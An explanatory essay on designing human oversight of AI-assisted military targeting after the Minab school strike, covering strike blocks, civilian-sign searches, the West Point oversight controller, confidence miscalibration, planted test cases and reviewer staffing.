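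A hurried officer can ignore a warning and let the attack go ahead, but a block stops the attack until somebody acts. A senior officer could still lift the block by giving her name and a reason. In the example of 200 first-day targets with warnings about old intelligence, a block would delay attacks on 198 lawful targets to protect two civilian sites. Officers under pressure might start lifting blocks by habit, so someone should count how often they do it.

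New evidence must also reach the record. At least two American intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder. Unless engineers connect them, a block could hold up a target even though another agency already has a fresh image of it, or miss a note like the one from 2019.

### Searching for reasons not to attack

Most targeting software looks for things to attack, but the same methods can search for signs that a site is civilian, such as a playground, a business listing or a row of school buses. Designers can set a low threshold for these alerts, because a false alarm takes a reviewer only a few minutes to check, while a missed sign may lead to many deaths.

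Palantir's Collateral Concern Check works this way, according to engineers at the company who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The software searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and similar places. It always consults the global no-strike list, and commanders choose the other data, the size of the circle and how many times to run the check. Those settings matter a great deal. For example, a circle with a 500-metre radius covers 25 times the area of one with a 100-metre radius.

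No-strike lists go out of date, so Palantir wants to add sources such as phone locations, social media and reports from aid workers. A related program, Target Workbench, can use AI to search text, photographs and video for signs of civilians. A targeting officer confirms or rejects each finding, and confirmed findings can go into the next check.

A search that finds no sign of civilian use could be falsely reassuring. Suppose that 2 percent of old military sites have become civilian, and that a search finds evidence of this at 80 percent of them and raises no false alarms. After an empty result, the chance that a site is civilian falls from 2 percent to 0.4 percent. In a town with few online records, where the search finds evidence at only 20 percent of the converted sites, the chance falls only to 1.6 percent. The screen should therefore list what the software searched and how good the coverage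 is, instead of showing a green tick. An enemy could also post a false school listing to protect a barracks, which is a reason to send alerts to a person instead of letting the software delete targets automatically.

Larry Lewis complains that militaries rarely ask for such features, which suggests that the obstacle is partly political. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for reducing civilian harm called for mapping civilians' locations in real time, but the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to Allam (2026) in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. Current and former officials told her that the policies would almost certainly have reduced harm. Some senators now want to regulate military AI, though Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, see important gaps in the protection of civilians.

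### What Central Command changed after Minab

Central Command has since adopted some of these ideas. According to The Yeshiva World, which partly credits Bloomberg, the command worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also added more public information and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

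These are sensible uses of AI because the software searches for contradictions that staff don't have time to find. But The Yeshiva World doesn't report how many sites the software has flagged or how many of those flags were correct.

The Maven Smart System also can't correct the military's authoritative databases. An analyst might learn from a flag that a building is a school and drop it from today's target list, but the old entry could return in a later list. To prevent this, the flag would have to go to the agency responsible for the record, with a deadline for a reply, and the target would have to stay blocked until the agency replied.

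### Asking for the reviewer's answer first

Targeting software can hide its label until the reviewer has entered hers. Suppose she and the software each answer a yes-or-no question about 1,000 targets, each is right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. On average, they will disagree on 180 targets and agree on a wrong answer for 10. If a second reviewer settled every disagreement correctly, only those 10 mistakes would remain. If the first reviewer instead saw the software's label and always accepted it, 100 mistakes would remain.

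Settling the 180 disagreements would take 90 hours at half an hour each, and the first reviewer would have to study every target instead of glancing at a label. That is too slow for a wide search with thousands of boxes, but it is better suited to the later steps, when the staff decide what a building is used for or how much civilian harm they would accept.

Answering first doesn't make people stick to their answers. In the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, participants answered before the robot did, but changed their answers most of the time when it disagreed. Answering first helps because it creates a record, which lets the software send every changed answer to someone else. Two answers also aren't independent if both rely on the same old file. A reviewer who read that the Minab building was military would have agreed with software that used the same entry.

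### The West Point controller

These checks take time, so an army may want to concentrate them on the riskiest targets. Lowrance and colleagues proposed a way to do this around 2022, in a paper in West Point's online archive. They worried that satellites and AI could quickly produce thousands of possible targets, leaving a long queue for analysts to inspect. The controller they proposed selects which steps a person must check for each target.

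It has two main inputs: the detector's confidence in its label, from 0 to 100, and the commander's tolerance for risk, which she sets with a knob. She might turn the knob down in a city full of civilians, and up if the enemy were about to overrun her troops in open country.

The controller uses fuzzy logic, which lets a number belong partly to two categories. In the paper's example, a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 as half moderate and half high. Nine rules link these categories to a score for human involvement: 0 for minimum, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for maximum. Four rules apply here, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The scores in this table are partly invented, because designers can set their own.

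| Confidence | Risk tolerance | Weight | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| High | Moderate | 0.25 | 0 |
| Moderate | Low | 0.25 | 1 |
| High | Low | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The weighted average is 0.5, so the target gets moderate oversight. Software does the steps, but a person inspects its work if the detector's confidence or the estimated risk from the attack fails to meet a strict threshold. A result above 0.75 would mean maximum oversight, in which a person verifies the output of every step. A result below 0.25 would mean minimum oversight, in which software does everything up to the final approval. At all three levels, an officer makes the final decision to attack.

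The controller is attractive because commanders openly choose how much risk to accept, instead of leaving tired staff to decide which checks to skip. But Lowrance and colleagues had not tested it and left experiments to future work.

### When the confidence score is wrong

The controller depends on a number that can be badly wrong. In the kind of detector that Lowrance and colleagues describe, the last step turns a raw score z for each type of object into a share of the total:

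share for type i = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (sum of e^(z) over all types)

Suppose a detector is trained to recognize only tanks, army trucks and rocket launchers, and gives a school bus raw scores of 1, 5 and 2 for those categories. Converted to percentages, the scores are about 2, 94 and 5. The 94 percent means only that the bus looks much more like an army truck than like a tank or a launcher. Engineers can add a category for "none of these", but the detector may still misclassify objects unlike any in its training data.

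The experimental Air Force tool reported 90 percent confidence but was right 25 percent of the time. If the controller received 1,000 detections like these and the commander had a high risk tolerance, it would assign them minimum oversight, and 750 wrong ones would reach the final officer before anyone had checked an image. Moderate oversight might not help, because its strict threshold uses the same confidence score. The final officer would then be the only safeguard, at the point where automation bias is most dangerous.

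Such errors also tend to happen at the same time. Lowrance and colleagues warn that a detector trained on exposed targets in summer is likely to make mistakes with half-hidden ones in winter. The first heavy snow could make hundreds of scores unreliable on the same day. If the enemy attacked that day, the commander would probably turn the knob towards more risk, and the controller would remove human checks when they were most needed.

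Even a perfect confidence score would not show who owned the trucks in a yard. The design can also take other inputs, such as the likelihood of civilian harm, which the paper suggests. A designer should add the age of the evidence, and require full human checking whenever the evidence is old or civilians may be near, whatever the score.

Random checks would expose the worst failures. Suppose reviewers inspect a random 5 percent of the 1,000 targets that the controller would otherwise let through each day. If the detector is right 90 percent of the time, as it reports, they should find about five mistakes among those 50 targets. If its real accuracy is 25 percent, they will find about 37 and know on the first day that something is wrong. A smaller decline, to 85 percent, would take about a week to detect.

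### Planting known mistakes

Random checks measure the software. An army could also test the people who review its proposals by planting wrong ones, such as a school still labeled as a military site, in their daily queue as well as in exercises. It should plant some correct proposals too, since a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Planting twenty wrong proposals a day would give 200 in ten days. If reviewers rejected 160 of them, their true rejection rate for wrong proposals would probably lie between 74 and 85 percent. Reviewing the planted cases would take ten hours of staff time a day, at half an hour each. The cases might also keep reviewers alert, because people are worse at noticing things they rarely see, and prompt feedback would show reviewers what they had missed.

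A planted mistake must never lead to a real attack, so engineers would have to withdraw each case as soon as the reviewer answered and make it impossible for the software to send the case to a weapon. An army that didn't trust that barrier could plant mistakes only in exercises, but reviewers might be more careful there because they know they are being watched.

Braga and colleagues would also measure how often people override the software and how long they take to approve its recommendations. Those figures are easy to collect. Planted mistakes would help show whether a low override rate came from good software or careless reviewing.

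There is also a legal argument for such testing. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that a commander's duty to verify targets extends to the reliability of the AI and its data, and that having a person present does not satisfy this duty if poorly tested software has shaped what she sees. Courts have not settled this, but the treaty requires commanders to do everything "feasible", and software makes more checks feasible by reducing the work they take.

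Planted cases can't show what happened after real strikes. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one "checks the answer afterwards", because an army that doesn't assess the effects of its strikes can't tell whether its tools make things better or worse.

### How many targets reviewers can check

Suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets a day and each takes 30 minutes to review. That makes 500 hours of work a day, so an army would need about 63 reviewers working eight-hour shifts, before allowing for days off. If each target takes two hours, it would need 250. If two people must check each target separately, the number of reviewers doubles.

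The war in Iran reached that pace on its first day. After three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures in Al-Monitor (2026). Reviewing 500 targets a day would require about 10 reviewers on duty at all times if each target took half an hour, or 42 if each took two hours. A large military can staff those positions if it plans to.

If it does not, something else has to give. Ten reviewers working around the clock can check 480 targets a day at half an hour each. If 1,000 arrive, the backlog grows by 520 a day, and after three days a new target waits more than three days for its turn while the evidence gets older. If the reviewers try to keep up, they have about 14 minutes for each target. An army can avoid both problems by limiting the flow:

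maximum targets per day = 24 × reviewers on duty ÷ hours per target

This limit should apply before targets reach the reviewers, who should get the most important ones first and keep some time in reserve for surprises. Armies already do something similar when they have too few aircraft, ranking targets and drawing a cut line. Review time is also scarce, but a shortage is easier to overlook because reviewers can get through more targets by spending less time on each.

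Planted mistakes could show how much time a proper review takes. In this invented example, 50 of the day's 1,000 proposals are wrong.

| Time per target | Reviewers on duty around the clock | Mistakes caught | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1.4 | 20% | 40 |
| 10 minutes | 7 | 60% | 20 |
| 30 minutes | 21 | 90% | 5 |
| 2 hours | 83 | 94% | 3 |

With these numbers, half an hour per target is far better than ten minutes, while two hours requires 62 more reviewers on duty to stop two more mistakes. An army could instead spend two hours on each of the 200 targets with old evidence or civilians nearby, and half an hour on each of the rest. That would take 800 hours, or about 33 reviewers on duty around the clock. Varying the review time by target is the useful part of the controller's approach, and it works without trusting the detector's confidence.

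Defense One (2026) argues that in Minab, targets were being produced faster than people could validate them. The New Arab's report that analysts could not update all the information on their targets supports this. But the building had been on file for years, so too little checking was being done long before the first day. Limiting the number of new targets would have helped only if staff had spent the time this freed on the oldest records.

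### When delay also costs lives

Many officers would object that these checks protect some civilians at the expense of soldiers and other civilians whom the enemy will kill. David Deptula, who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that strict rules made the United States pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. "How many people died because we didn't take them out that night?" he asked. Lowrance and colleagues make a similar point about large wars, where any enemy launcher left alone may fire first.

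The objection is strong for a launcher that is about to fire and weak for a building that has stood in the same place for years. A check is worth the delay when:

chance of a mistake × share of mistakes caught × civilian deaths avoided > chance the enemy acts in the meantime × deaths that would cause

One speed of review does not suit every target, as two examples with invented numbers show. In the first, a building has a 1 percent chance of being a school with 150 people inside. A check that catches 90 percent of mistakes would save 1.35 lives on average. If waiting carries a 0.1 percent chance of an attack that kills 20 people, the delay would lose 0.02 lives on average. In the second, a launcher is on an empty road, and there is a 0.1 percent chance that striking it is a mistake that would kill five civilians. The same check would save 0.0045 lives on average, but waiting carries a 10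 percent chance that the launcher kills ten people, an average loss of one life. The law requires more than comparing these averages.

Minab was the slower kind of case. Albergotti reports that the base would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list built up over decades. Planners can check such lists in peacetime, and they can leave a doubtful building out of the first night's strikes without delaying the others.

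Some delays also come mainly from waiting for approval rather than from checking facts. Deptula said that in the early months in Afghanistan, the four-star general in charge of Central Command had to approve every bomb. Lowrance and colleagues suggest giving several officers the authority to approve attacks, and sending targets from a busy headquarters to a quieter one that shares the area. That would reduce the wait for approval without cutting the time spent on each review.

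Waiting can also turn out well. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, flying an F-16 in Afghanistan, saw fighters in a town firing on an American convoy. He could lawfully have bombed them, but he feared for the people in nearby buildings and judged that the fire was doing little damage, so he held off. Fifteen minutes later a gunship arrived and destroyed the firing positions. This is weak evidence because it is only one case, and the convoy might have been less lucky.

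Deptula thinks tools for reducing civilian harm would be no use in a war with China, where he expects thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day. He may be right about an invasion fleet at sea, which has few civilians near it. He is less convincing about cutting China's supply routes, because civilians use railways and bridges too. Reviewing 10,000 targets a day for half an hour each would take 625 people working eight-hour shifts, with about 208 on duty at any time. Warships and missile batteries would take less time to review, but the army would have to train its reviewers before the war began.
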